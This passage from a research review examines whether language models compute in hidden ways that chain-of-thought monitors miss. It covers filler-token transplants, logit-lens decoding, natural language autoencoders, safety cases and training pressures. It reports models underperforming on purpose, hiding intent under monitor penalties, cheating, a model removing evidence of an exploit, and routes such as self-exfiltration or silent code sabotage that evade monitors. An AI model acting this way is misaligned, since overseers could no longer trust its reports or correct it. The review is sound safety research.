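The donor's answer rose sharply in rank on every task but seldom reached the top. Even when the model had answered the donor question correctly and the target question wrongly, the swap was complete only 22 percent of the time. This is probably because the target question is still in the prompt, where the answer position can attend to it directly, so the model gets conflicting information. In the systems of equations, the transplant changed the answer in 35 percent of pairs, but mostly to a number other than the donor's answer. The model therefore relies partly on the filler, but information can also reach the answer by other routes.

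A more precise version of the test also supports the logit lens. In the two-fact task, the lens often found the first atomic number at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Transplanting only those 12 produced 93 percent of the full effect on the rank, while transplanting the other 41 had little effect and never swapped the answer. For the second number, 16 positions produced 85 percent of the effect. The lens had identified the positions that mattered for the answer, which would be unlikely if it were only finding by-products.

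### A gain without access to the question

Baherwani and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. They first had Qwen3-235B count the variables in a piece of code. A list of animals as filler helped the model a lot, while Fibonacci numbers helped only a little.

Using a technique called activation patching, they ran the model with Fibonacci filler but replaced the vectors at all filler positions in one of its 94 layers with those from a run with animal filler. Patches at layers 0 to 30 closed at least 93 percent of the accuracy gap between the two fillers. The effect fell to 40 percent at layer 60 and was slightly negative from layer 70 onward. Patching a single position had no effect.

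Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in early layers, though they caution that early vectors may influence later computation without containing a useful result. The success at layer 0 is weak evidence for an early origin, because replacing the vectors there is almost the same as replacing the words. The decline at higher layers is more informative, because a patch at layer 60 cannot change what later positions have already read from the filler at lower layers. Later positions therefore probably read much of the useful information from the filler somewhere between layers 30 and 70.

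They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct answer from the vectors averaged over the filler. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. At layer 75, the probes were right 70 percent of the time with animals as filler, 55 percent with Fibonacci numbers and 56 percent without filler. So more information about the answer was available with animals, the filler that helped the model more, but a probe can't show that the model uses this information.

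The result hardest to reconcile with hidden computation comes from four-digit multiplication. With no solved examples in the prompt, counting filler raised accuracy from 57.3 to 60.9 percent. Baherwani and colleagues then blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before the filler, including the question, and accuracy was still 60.7 percent. Those positions had no access to the numbers, so the model couldn't have worked on the multiplication there, and something else must have produced the gain.

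The gain is small for a test of 1,000 problems, and the figures vary between runs. In another set of runs, the model scored about 42 percent without filler, compared with 57 percent here. The gain appeared there too, with scores of 47.2 percent for ordinary filler and 48.8 percent for blocked filler.

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler may help by changing how the model distributes its attention or by shifting the position of the answer. They also cite Shi and colleagues, who attributed gains from meaningless tokens to shifts in the model's activations and reproduced them by intervening on the model directly.

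These findings don't contradict the transplants, which involved a different model and different tasks. In DeepSeek V3, the dots contain information about the particular question, and changing that information changes the answer. But a gain from filler tokens doesn't by itself show that a model is doing hidden work on a problem, so anyone who finds one in a new model would need to run a transplant or a masking test before drawing that conclusion.

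### Decoding the filler without knowing the answer

To check whether 77 appears at a dot, a researcher has to know to look for 77, and an auditor usually wouldn't.

*Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Bharadwaj, 2024) was an early attempt to recover hidden steps on the 3SUM task, which involves finding three inputs that add up to zero. The model had four layers, like the ones Pfau and colleagues trained. In the first two layers, the logit lens mostly showed numbers from the calculation. Filler tokens began to appear in the third layer and dominated the fourth, where the numbers often ranked second. Bharadwaj then had the model write the most probable non-filler token at each step, which recovered text resembling the original reasoning and left the answers unchanged.

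This was an easy case because half of the training examples contained written steps. The method also fed each recovered token back into the model, so the model may simply have switched to the written reasoning it had learned.

Brauer and colleagues' method leaves the text unchanged and needs no training or labelled examples. It has four stages:

1. Record the residual stream at every layer and filler position. With 50 dots, this gives about 3,000 vectors.
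2. Apply the logit lens to the vectors in the upper half of the model, where it is more reliable. For each token, subtract its average probability at the same layer and position across all the questions. This removes tokens that score highly whatever the question is, such as those related to formatting.
3. Add up each token's scores across layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest. A number that appears faintly at many dots can make the list, and so can one that appears strongly at a few.
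4. Give the list to another language model, called the judge, and ask which numbers or things the first model was "thinking about". The judge doesn't get the question or the answer, but for sums it is told how many numbers to name.

In one of these lists, the top token is the Chinese word for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93", with "5", "Np" and "Californ" further down. The question was evidently about boron (atomic number 5) and neptunium (93). These numbers add up to 98, the atomic number of californium, so "Californ" may be a trace of the total.

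The next table shows how often the method recovered the hidden value when the model had answered correctly. A recovery counts if the value is among the top two candidates. For two facts, both numbers must be in the top two. The judges were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Task and model | No judge (percent) | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 94.3 |
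| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2 | 51.1 | 82.3 |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 90.0 |
| Letter in a name, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 92.7 |
| Letter in a name, Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 83.9 | 90.2 |
| System of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

Recovery ranges from 35 to 85 percent without a judge and from 82 to 94 percent with the better judge. In the equations, the target is the value of the variable in the middle of the chain. Failures to recover it are still informative, because when that value isn't the top-ranked number, the next value in the chain is two-thirds of the time.

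The method also worked on Kimi K2.5 with its written reasoning suppressed. Without a judge, both atomic numbers ranked in the top two in 81 percent of cases.

### What the judge contributes

The judge contributes a lot on DeepSeek V3's two-fact questions, so it may be guessing. Brauer and colleagues first tested this by giving the judge the list from a different question of the same kind. Accuracy fell to about 1 percent or less, so general knowledge of the task is not enough for the judge to find the answer.

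They then removed everything but the numbers from the lists. Sonnet's accuracy fell from 82 to 36 percent on DeepSeek V3 and from 90 to 73 percent on Kimi K2, about the same as with no judge. The names of elements on the list evidently help the judge choose the right numbers. On the equations, which have no such clues, the judge barely improves accuracy.

In a third test, they kept the element names but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones. Accuracy fell to 39 percent for DeepSeek V3 and 28 percent for Kimi K2. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects from the listed candidates rather than generating its own. That conclusion is too strong, because in the cases it got right, the judge named both numbers even though they had been removed. It presumably worked them out from the element names. Those names still come from the model's internal vectors, but the judge may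 be reporting a number that the model had not yet retrieved.

### What an auditor would need

The method requires access to the model's internal vectors, so only the companies that run Claude, Gemini and GPT models could use it on them. Saving the vectors took about 50 megabytes per question in Brauer and colleagues' experiments. That would be a lot to store for every conversation, but an auditor could save them only for suspicious stretches of filler.

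The second stage also needs many questions with the same filler in the same place, while an auditor may have only one odd transcript. In a test with ten dots, skipping the subtraction lowered Sonnet's accuracy on the two-fact questions only from 82 to 74 percent. With counting filler, skipping it improved some of Haiku's results, since the subtraction can remove digits that are part of the calculation.

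A bigger problem is that the auditor is looking for things like an intention to deceive, which no single token represents. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate values are numbers, elements or cities, which have names in the vocabulary, so someone can check them. A capable judge might infer an intention to deceive from related words on the list, but they didn't test this. The logit lens also misses computation in the attention patterns and in parts of the vectors that don't correspond to any token.

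Nothing pushed any of the models to hide what they were computing, either. A reader of Bharadwaj's forum post, *understanding hidden computations in chain of thought*, made the same objection to the 3SUM work. The reader argued that replacing each written step with a dot doesn't push a model to change how it computes, so its steps should stay easy to read. The reader proposed harder tests, such as giving the model fewer dots than steps, or training it against a second model that tries to work out the answer from its filler.

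Baherwani and colleagues mention related work by Fang and Marks, who used the logit lens to reconstruct the reasoning of a model trained to write in a cipher. This suggests that internal reading can work on encoded reasoning, but a cipher disguises the text and not necessarily the model's internal vectors. Brauer and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work on a model trained to spread out its computation or make it look harmless.

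### Translating activations into sentences

Newer methods try to describe a model's internal state in whole sentences, which could in principle express a goal. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that training one on about a million examples took only 10 GPU hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

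Activation oracles' answers are hard to trust. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination, vagueness and the lack of any way to verify that an answer is faithful. An oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. Given the vector at a dot, it might recover the words "iridium" and "bromine" and supply their atomic numbers, 77 and 35, from its own knowledge, even if the model had never retrieved those numbers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for specific concepts.

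A natural language autoencoder has two parts. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Developers train them together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, on the theory that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must capture what is in it. But the score for this closeness applies to the description as a whole. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that nothing in this training forces a description to be faithful, yet users rely mainly on the score. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both parts start out by training on summaries of the text before each activation. The descriptions may therefore lean towards what a reader of the text already knows.

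*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless uses these autoencoders to audit models before release. The descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned about being graded when neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview removed evidence of an exploit, the descriptions characterised this as an attempt to avoid detection. These cases come closer to recovering an intention than anything in the filler experiments. But no one can check the descriptions against what the models intended, because there is no independent record of it.

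Bazzani and Mossing therefore built tests with known answers for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Qwen identified an essay writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself, so the descriptions can reveal information that the model's direct answers leave out.

Their test closest to the filler experiments used maths problems that Qwen had to answer immediately. A judge counted a description as successful if it mentioned a plausible technique for the problem, such as Vieta's formula. This standard is lenient because the model may have used a different technique. Performance rose early in the autoencoder's training and later declined, even as the rebuilt vectors kept getting closer to the originals. So better reconstruction can come with descriptions that reveal less about how the model reached its answer.

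Bazzani and Mossing also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who tried to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods based on activations, including natural language autoencoders, predicted this no better than reading the transcript did. Bazzani and Mossing think the activations may contain little information about what the model would do under other circumstances.

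Describing every token of a long transcript is also impractical, so an auditor has to choose which ones to describe. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied this choice using 4.7 million descriptions from cases of concealment and of prompt injection, where someone plants text to take control of a model. On three of four datasets, describing 5 percent of the tokens was almost as likely to reveal the threat as describing all of them.

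Bazzani and Mossing instead averaged the activations over a stretch of text and described the average. This made it easier to detect that Qwen had invented a fact, if the stretch was no longer than the invented passage, because the signal was present throughout that passage. But it made a secret word harder to recover, because the word showed up mainly at one point. Averaging over a row of dots could also make the 77 and the 35 harder to recover, since they appear most clearly at different positions.

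## What hidden computation a monitor could miss

A CoT monitor sees only the model's text and sometimes a record of its actions. It will miss harmful reasoning if that reasoning is short enough to fit within the model's opaque serial depth, the model is disposed to do it without writing it out, and neither the text nor the actions reveal it.

Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software, tries to slip a security flaw into a program. It could be caught in any of three ways. It might need to write notes to work out a good flaw, it might mention the flaw in its reasoning without needing to because that is how it usually works, or a reviewer might find the flaw in the code even if the reasoning doesn't reveal it. Filler experiments only help to predict whether the agent would need the notes.

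Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, proposes a safety case, which is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Schulz's example of a dangerous action is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself off its developer's servers. The developer first shows that the model can't do this without its chain of thought, and then that a monitor would detect it if the model used its chain of thought to do it. If both claims hold, the developer doesn't have to know what the model is disposed to do, because the model would fail if it tried silently and the monitor would catch it if it reasoned in text. The argument allows the model to reason silently about harmless things and to write reasoning that played no part in its answer.

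The claim about what the model can't do depends on tests that forbid written reasoning, and Schulz describes two ways these tests can go wrong. A test overestimates the model's capacity for unwritten reasoning if the model manages to reason in its answer, and underestimates it if the model has too little room to compute. For the second problem, Schulz cites the filler results of Pfau and colleagues. Filler nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations, so a developer who tests only immediate answers could badly underestimate what a model can do without written reasoning. A model might also underperform on these tests on purpose.

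Being able to reason silently is different from keeping the result secret. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists "Opaque reasoning" and "Secret keeping" as separate capabilities. But Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggests that models that reason a lot without text might drift further from human patterns of thought, since human writing no longer constrains their reasoning, and might be more likely to scheme. This is a conjecture, and measuring how well models answer without a chain of thought doesn't test it.

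### Ordinary words as filler

Deleting filler such as dots would remove very little of the room a model has for silent computation, because its layers also run at ordinary words. A model that writes 5,000 tokens of honest reasoning about a software bug has 5,000 positions at which it can also process something it never mentions, while most experiments use a few hundred filler tokens at most. Readable words can also work as filler, since a list of animals helped Qwen3-235B count variables in code.

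Unlike fixed dots, ordinary reasoning also provides a written record of intermediate results. Suppose a coding agent has to explain how a payment system checks transfers, and does so honestly over several pages. The analysis can be as long as necessary because the agent writes out every step. The agent may then need only one short silent step to see which check would be easiest to leave out. Opaque serial depth limits only that last step, and a monitor would find nothing wrong with the analysis before it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, as a related limitation of their measure, that a readable point in a computation shows part of its state at that moment and doesn't explain the whole algorithm.

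It's less clear how much of this room a model can use. When the filler is dots, the model has almost nothing to work out about the next token, but when it is writing a sensible argument, it has to choose each next word, which may leave less capacity for anything else. Brauer and colleagues found that scrambled filler helped less than orderly filler, which suggests that a position's usefulness depends on what the model has to process there. Baherwani and colleagues say they didn't test natural reasoning text as filler.

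In one related experiment, Qwen3-235B saw two grade-school maths problems at once and reasoned about them in order. Training rewarded it for solving the second problem while keeping the reasoning about that problem a small share of the total. The model did this by padding its reasoning about the first problem, rather than by working on the second while writing about the first. Deleting the reasoning about the first problem didn't lower its accuracy on the second, whereas deleting the reasoning about the second did. The experiment therefore showed no sign of hidden work, but padding was an easy way to earn the reward, and the model had little reason to find a harder one. A better test would ask a model to write a page about one thing and then immediately answer a hard question about another, with both in the prompt from the start.

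### Short decisions

Some harmful behaviour takes very little reasoning. A model can recognise that a prompt looks like a test just by matching it to a familiar pattern, and if it has the right answer, it can deliberately do worse by picking another. Korbak and colleagues expect such cases to matter more as people come to routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. For instance, an agent that can approve payments can do damage with a one-word answer.

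In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) show how early a model can settle on an answer without saying so. They tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions and tried to identify the model's final answer at each point in its chain of thought. They used three methods: applying a probe to the model's internal vectors, cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer, and having a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judge whether the model had committed to an answer.

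On MMLU-Redux, which has mostly factual questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor could identify the answer only much later. On GPQA Diamond, which has harder science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the monitor improved during the reasoning. A difference near zero between the two rates means that the answer became readable in the text about as fast as in the vectors.

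| Difference in rate of improvement, probe and monitor | MMLU-Redux | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is strong for DeepSeek-R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose difference on the hard questions is still about half that on the easy ones. Among versions of DeepSeek-R1, the probe could read the answer early in the largest model's reasoning, but in the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, its accuracy started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the reasoning. A large model may therefore need little or no written reasoning for a task that a small model can do only by thinking in text.

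This shows that a model can hold a decision internally through a long stretch of text that reads as if it were still undecided. It doesn't show a model keeping an answer secret, because the monitor was instructed not to name an answer until the text supported one, and the text eventually did. But if a model had decided to underperform, nothing in the architecture would force later text to reveal it.

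Hidden computation makes a clean chain of thought hard to interpret in the cases where developers would most like to rely on it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model probably wasn't underperforming strategically. The review also caught many cases of cheating, so GPT-5 wrote down some of its misbehaviour. But a model might not need to write down a decision to give a worse answer to a single question. The review is better evidence against underperformance that takes planning, such as failing believably at a long software task or keeping scores consistent across hundreds of different tests. METR didn't treat the reasoning as sufficient on its own, and also relied on OpenAI's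 answers to a checklist of questions about the model.

### Long plans and the limits of the cache

The steps of a plan to copy a model off a server depend on each other. The model has to find a way out, learn whether it works, and use the result to decide what to do next. Subramani roughly estimates that even GPT-6 Astra can follow only four or five links between facts without writing anything. A real plan also depends on many facts that don't exist yet when the model starts, such as what a command will return. The model can't work these out silently, and preparing for every possible result would multiply the work at each step.

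The number of layers limits how far a model can build such a plan in the KV cache, even if it adds a little at each token. The cache lasts as long as the text does, so a model that concludes at the 50th token that it is in a test can still read that conclusion 10,000 tokens later. But any later computation that builds on that conclusion has to happen in higher layers. If each step of a plan takes five layers, a 60-layer model can take twelve steps before it reaches the top, and more tokens won't give it a thirteenth unless it writes some of its reasoning down.

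A standard transformer can retain a hidden conclusion for a long time, but it can't keep building on it. This is only partly reassuring about long plans.

A model may not have to carry a plan forward from one token to the next. At every token, it runs the same weights on the same prompt, plus whatever text has appeared since, so if these led it to a certain intention at one token, they may well do so again at the next. The number of layers limits how many steps of reasoning can go into each derivation, but a model that keeps reaching the same conclusion can act on it consistently through a very long task. It can't use this method to work out a more elaborate plan at token 5,000 than it could have worked out from the same information at token 50.

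An agent's environment can also store its plan. For example, an agent that returns to a half-finished change in a program can see from the files what remains to be done. File contents, test results and error messages enter the model as text at the first layer, so a step that depends on twenty earlier ones may take only a little silent reasoning if the files already contain their results.

Using files and tool outputs to carry information between steps doesn't break the depth limit, since that text counts as readable. But a person might read every file and still not recognise a plan. A sabotaged program might contain only ordinary-looking code, with each harmful choice made in a single forward pass when the opportunity came up. How much a model could do this way depends on whether the next move is obvious from the current state of the work. Taking small opportunities as they arise would be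 much easier than making an early move that only made sense as preparation for something many steps later. For that, the model would have to look that far ahead within a single pass or write the reasoning down.

The traces also give a monitor more to examine. It can compare the code with the reasoning, ask why the agent opened a certain file, or run the program. Anthropic seems to treat this as a separate safeguard. One of its risk reports lists limited opaque reasoning among its main claims and discusses constraints on the spread of complex plans in another section.

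### An unwritten rule check during multiplication

Baherwani and colleagues tested whether filler could help a model do two tasks at once when only one showed in its output. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-235B to multiply two four-digit numbers without any written reasoning. The system prompt required the model to write "N/A" instead of the product if the product had a certain property. The model therefore had to check for the property before it started its answer, and neither the filler nor the answer contained any working.

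The table shows how often each model wrote "N/A" when the rule required it.

| The model must write "N/A" if | Opus 4.5, no filler (percent) | Opus 4.5, filler | Qwen3-235B, no filler | Qwen3-235B, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product is odd | 33.5 | 44.5 | 0.0 | 98.8 |
| The product leaves 2 when divided by 3 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 |
| Four times the product leaves 5 when divided by 7 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

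Opus 4.5 improved by 11 points on the easiest rule but did not improve significantly on the others. Baherwani and colleagues give this result more weight than Qwen's much larger gains because Opus 4.5 multiplied as accurately with the extra rule as without it, whereas Qwen's accuracy fell.

The easiest rule depends on whether the product is odd, which the model can determine without computing the product. A product is odd exactly when both numbers are odd, so for 4,735 × 2,951 the model only has to check the last digits, 5 and 1. The rule about division by 3 has a longer shortcut. The digits of 4,735 add up to 19, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and those of 2,951 add up to 17, which leaves 2. Multiplying the remainders gives 2, so the rule applies. Division by 7 has no digit trick as simple as these, and neither model made any progress on that rule.

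Opus 4.5 gets about 72 percent of such products right without filler, so it can almost certainly tell whether the last digit is odd. Its 33.5 percent looks more like a failure to apply the rule while doing another task. The same is true of Qwen, which never wrote "N/A" without filler but did so on nearly every odd product with it. Counting to 100 wouldn't teach a model to recognise odd numbers, but it may have led Qwen to follow an instruction it otherwise ignored. That would still matter for a monitor, because it would mean that filler can help a model act on a second goal alongside its visible task. But it would be weak evidence that filler lets a model do a more complex hidden calculation.

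The scores also cover only the problems to which the rule applied, so a model that wrote "N/A" every time would score 100 percent. To rule this out, we need to know how often the model wrote "N/A" when it should have given a product (a false positive). The paper's appendix gives a fuller breakdown for Qwen but not for Opus 4.5. Without filler, Qwen never wrote "N/A", so it had no false positives. With filler, its accuracy on even products fell from 69.4 to 52.1 percent. Baherwani and colleagues take the remaining accuracy as a sign that Qwen applied the rule selectively, and it does show that Qwen didn't write "N/A" every time. But false positives could explain the entire drop if Qwen wrote "N/A" for about a quarter of the even products.

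Opus 4.5's unchanged multiplication accuracy is reassuring if it covers all the problems to which the rule didn't apply, as Qwen's does in the appendix, because any false "N/A" would then have counted as a mistake. If it covers only the problems for which Opus 4.5 gave a number, it doesn't take false "N/A" answers into account. The gain also rests on few problems. Only about a quarter of random pairs have an odd product, and Qwen's results imply the same share here, so 11 points on a set of 1,000 problems is about 27 more correct uses of "N/A" out of roughly 240. That is probably more than noise, but it's a small basis for a general claim.

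The goal was also visible to anyone who could read the prompt. The experimenters wrote the rule and gave the model no reason to conceal it, and "N/A" is a conspicuous answer. An overseer who had never seen the rule could tell from a few dozen "N/A" answers that the products were odd. The experiment shows that a short check can run alongside a visible task without appearing in the text, which fits what Boppana and colleagues found about easy questions. It doesn't test a plan with several steps or a model that conceals its goal.

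### When a task needs written reasoning

Earlier research had made chains of thought look unreliable even without filler. In a typical experiment, researchers put a hint in the prompt, such as a note that the answer is B, and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in its chain of thought. Reasoning models that follow the hint often don't mention it. But a model can copy a suggested answer without any reasoning, so these experiments mostly test whether it tends to mention things it didn't need to write down.

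*CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*, published by METR in August 2025, separated clues that a model could use without its chain of thought from clues complex enough to require it. The models faced questions they couldn't feasibly answer without a clue. When using the clue required a chain of thought, METR reports, that chain of thought almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that the model was using the clue. A hint that says "B" can influence the answer without any visible reasoning, while a clue that takes several steps to decode forces the model to do some of its work where a monitor can see it. Schulz draws the same distinction from work by Emmons and colleagues, who found that current models report their steps faithfully when they need the chain of thought to reach the answer. He warns that future models might not.

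Later experiments support part of this account by testing whether a model's answer depends on what it has written. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that small models had solved correctly in at least three written steps. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. If the answer depends on the written steps, the error should often lead to a wrong answer.

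In Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, the error carried through in 3.9 percent of cases on grade-school maths, 22.3 percent on general knowledge questions and 40.9 percent on a set of harder reasoning tasks. These rates aren't quite comparable, because the errors were wrong numbers in the maths problems and wrong claims in the others. Jia and Mu therefore also tested wrong claims in grade-school maths, where 6.5 percent carried through, and wrong numbers in harder arithmetic, where 64.5 percent did. Difficulty mattered far more than the type of error. A Llama model showed the same pattern, and a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning followed errors less often overall.

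Jia and Mu argue that monitoring fails on easy tasks because the model's answer doesn't depend on its text, and on hard tasks because errors spread before a monitor can step in. Both claims seem too pessimistic. The model could keep writing after the false step, so on easy problems it may have recovered by redoing the sum in the visible text. And if the answer to a hard problem depends on the text, the text is useful to a monitor that reads it before the model acts. A different limitation, which Jia and Mu acknowledge, is that their results show that the text influences the answer, but not that it accurately describes what the model computed.

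Boppana and colleagues looked for moments when a model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden realisation. These appeared almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift in the model's internal answer, so they seem to reflect real uncertainty and not just a style of writing. However, results were inconsistent on whether the written change of mind and the internal shift came at the same point within a response.

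METR's finding applies only to clues that a model can't use without writing out its reasoning, and there are fewer of these as models get better at reasoning without writing. With no written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra solves almost twice as many competition maths problems as GPT-5.5. Astra might be able to immediately use a clue that a 2025 model had to work through in text, so a developer who wanted to rely on METR's result would have to recheck which tasks each new model still can't do without writing.

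## Whether training moves reasoning out of readable text

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. In its usual form, the method doesn't distinguish tokens that helped from those that didn't, so it reinforces a pointless sentence in a successful attempt along with the step that solved the problem. How training changes the reasoning therefore depends on which attempts score well.

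### Rewarding only correct answers

Rewarding only correct answers does nothing to keep a model's reasoning readable. Korbak and colleagues contrast this with earlier training, in which nearly all the pressure came from text that people had written or judged. They cite research from 2020 and 2022 in which language models drifted away from legible English when training rewarded only outcomes. But such a reward doesn't penalise readable text either, so a model that starts out reasoning in ordinary words should keep doing so unless less readable text works better or happens to appear often in successful attempts.

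*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages in its chain of thought as it improved at reasoning. This is a mild case of reasoning becoming less readable, since someone who reads those languages could still follow it.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, by Jozdien, found that DeepSeek-R1 often wrote gibberish while working on science questions. Jozdien used a copy of the model hosted by Targon. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated the test with a copy hosted by Novita. Both runs used 100 GPQA Diamond questions without the answer choices, with three attempts at each, and GPT-4o scored how hard the reasoning was to read.

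| DeepSeek-R1 | Targon (original) | Novita (repeat) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning with a score of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

On the questions where the original reasoning was most garbled, 78 percent of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48 percent in the repeat. nostalgebraist concluded that Targon had probably set the model up badly. Jozdien found this convincing and accepted that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Most of the gibberish was therefore probably caused by a hosting fault and not something R1 learned from reinforcement learning. Jozdien thought the paper's results for Qwen models might depend less on the host, but wasn't confident.

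Jozdien also pointed out that the garbled text might help a model reach the right answer, even if readable reasoning would help more. nostalgebraist agreed, and had claimed only that the garbled text was worse than readable reasoning. Showing that it was worse than no text would take a different test, such as cutting the reasoning off where it becomes illegible, which nostalgebraist didn't try. In the original paper, Jozdien had sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall relation between legibility and correctness, although on many individual questions the more legible attempts did clearly better or clearly worse.

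A commenter on *exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* suggests why such results might conflict. In one experiment, a model might write gibberish without using it. In another, it might use the gibberish but do just as well with readable text in its place. In a third, it might do worse without the gibberish. The commenter hypothesizes that models gradually learn to use the illegible text they produce, unless developers prevent it. Researchers could test this by following one model through training, deleting the garbled passages at each stage, and then replacing them with readable ones. If the model does equally well with the readable replacements, developers could restore legibility with little loss in performance.

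### Penalising length

A penalty on length affects every token, because each one costs something. Korbak and colleagues worry that it could lead a model to skip important steps in its text. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested this on three reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained them on 2,223 competition maths problems with three methods:

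- ThinkPrune cuts each attempt off at a fixed number of tokens and scores what is there. It puts no pressure on attempts that are already shorter than the limit.
- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and lowers the score for missing it in either direction.
- The group length penalty compares attempts at the same problem. If three correct attempts take 200, 400 and 600 tokens, their scores change by +0.5, 0 and −0.5, multiplied by a weight that the developer chooses. This keeps pushing towards shorter text however short the attempts already are.

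Lewis-Lim and colleagues then measured how well the chain of thought helped another model predict the trained model's answers to similar questions. Their score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the chain of thought provides. If a predictor is right 70 percent of the time without it and 79 percent with it, it gains 9 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 30 percent. The original models scored between 29.8 and 38.4 percent.

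Training significantly lowered this score in 11 of 15 cases. For Olmo3-7B, L1 shortened the chain of thought by about 70 percent, and the score fell from 38.4 to about 21 percent. But shorter text wasn't always less informative. The group length penalty cut Qwen3-8B's chain of thought by 65 percent, and the score rose from 29.8 to 33.1 percent.

Most of the losses came from models answering less consistently. If a model gives different answers to the same question on different attempts, no explanation can predict all of them. In a diabetes task, the original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99 percent of the others. After L1 training, it answered yes about half the time for patients in the prediabetic range, while its chain of thought still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. The answers no longer reliably followed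 the stated reason, so the text was less useful to an overseer trying to predict what the model would do.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added a cue to the prompt, such as a user's political leanings or the supposed opinion of medical colleagues, and checked whether a monitor could tell from the chain of thought that the cue had changed the answer. The shorter chains acknowledged the cue about as often as the original ones, except under very heavy compression. The drop in acknowledgment depended on how much training had shortened the text, not on its final length. A model can admit in one sentence that a cue influenced its answer, so even a strict length limit leaves room for it. Shortening could have a different effect on a plan that takes pages to work out.

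The forum post *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought* describes a length penalty that made a model's reasoning ambiguous. The model had to track coins through a series of flips, and the penalty led it to use abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with certainty. The task requires a running record of the coins, so the model can save tokens only by omitting part of that record or writing it more compactly. The abbreviations are therefore encoded reasoning rather than filler.

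### Penalising what the reasoning says

Developers could also lower a model's training score whenever a monitor flags its chain of thought. This makes the flagged passages less likely, but the model can avoid the penalty equally well by dropping a bad plan or by no longer writing it down. *CoT Monitoring* (Baker et al., 2025) found that strong pressure of this kind can lead models to hide their intent while they continue to misbehave. The paper suggests that developers may have to give up whatever they could gain by optimising the reasoning directly, which it calls a "monitorability tax".

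A penalty on final answers can have a similar effect on the reasoning because the two share weights. If training penalises answers that tell users they are wrong, the phrase "the user is wrong" may also become rarer in the reasoning, even though the model still detects the mistake. How much this happens presumably depends on how similar the answers and reasoning are, and how much the model uses the same internal mechanisms to produce them.

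Korbak and colleagues describe another indirect route, through developers' choices. Developers read chains of thought to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, such as a test that a model can pass by cheating. They are more likely to find the flaws that models write about than the ones that models exploit without comment. Over several training runs, the remaining flaws may increasingly reward cheating that leaves no trace in the text.

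### Which of these pressures would favour filler

These findings concern words, but together with the measured gains from filler, they suggest what to expect from dots. No experiment has directly tested the inference that follows.

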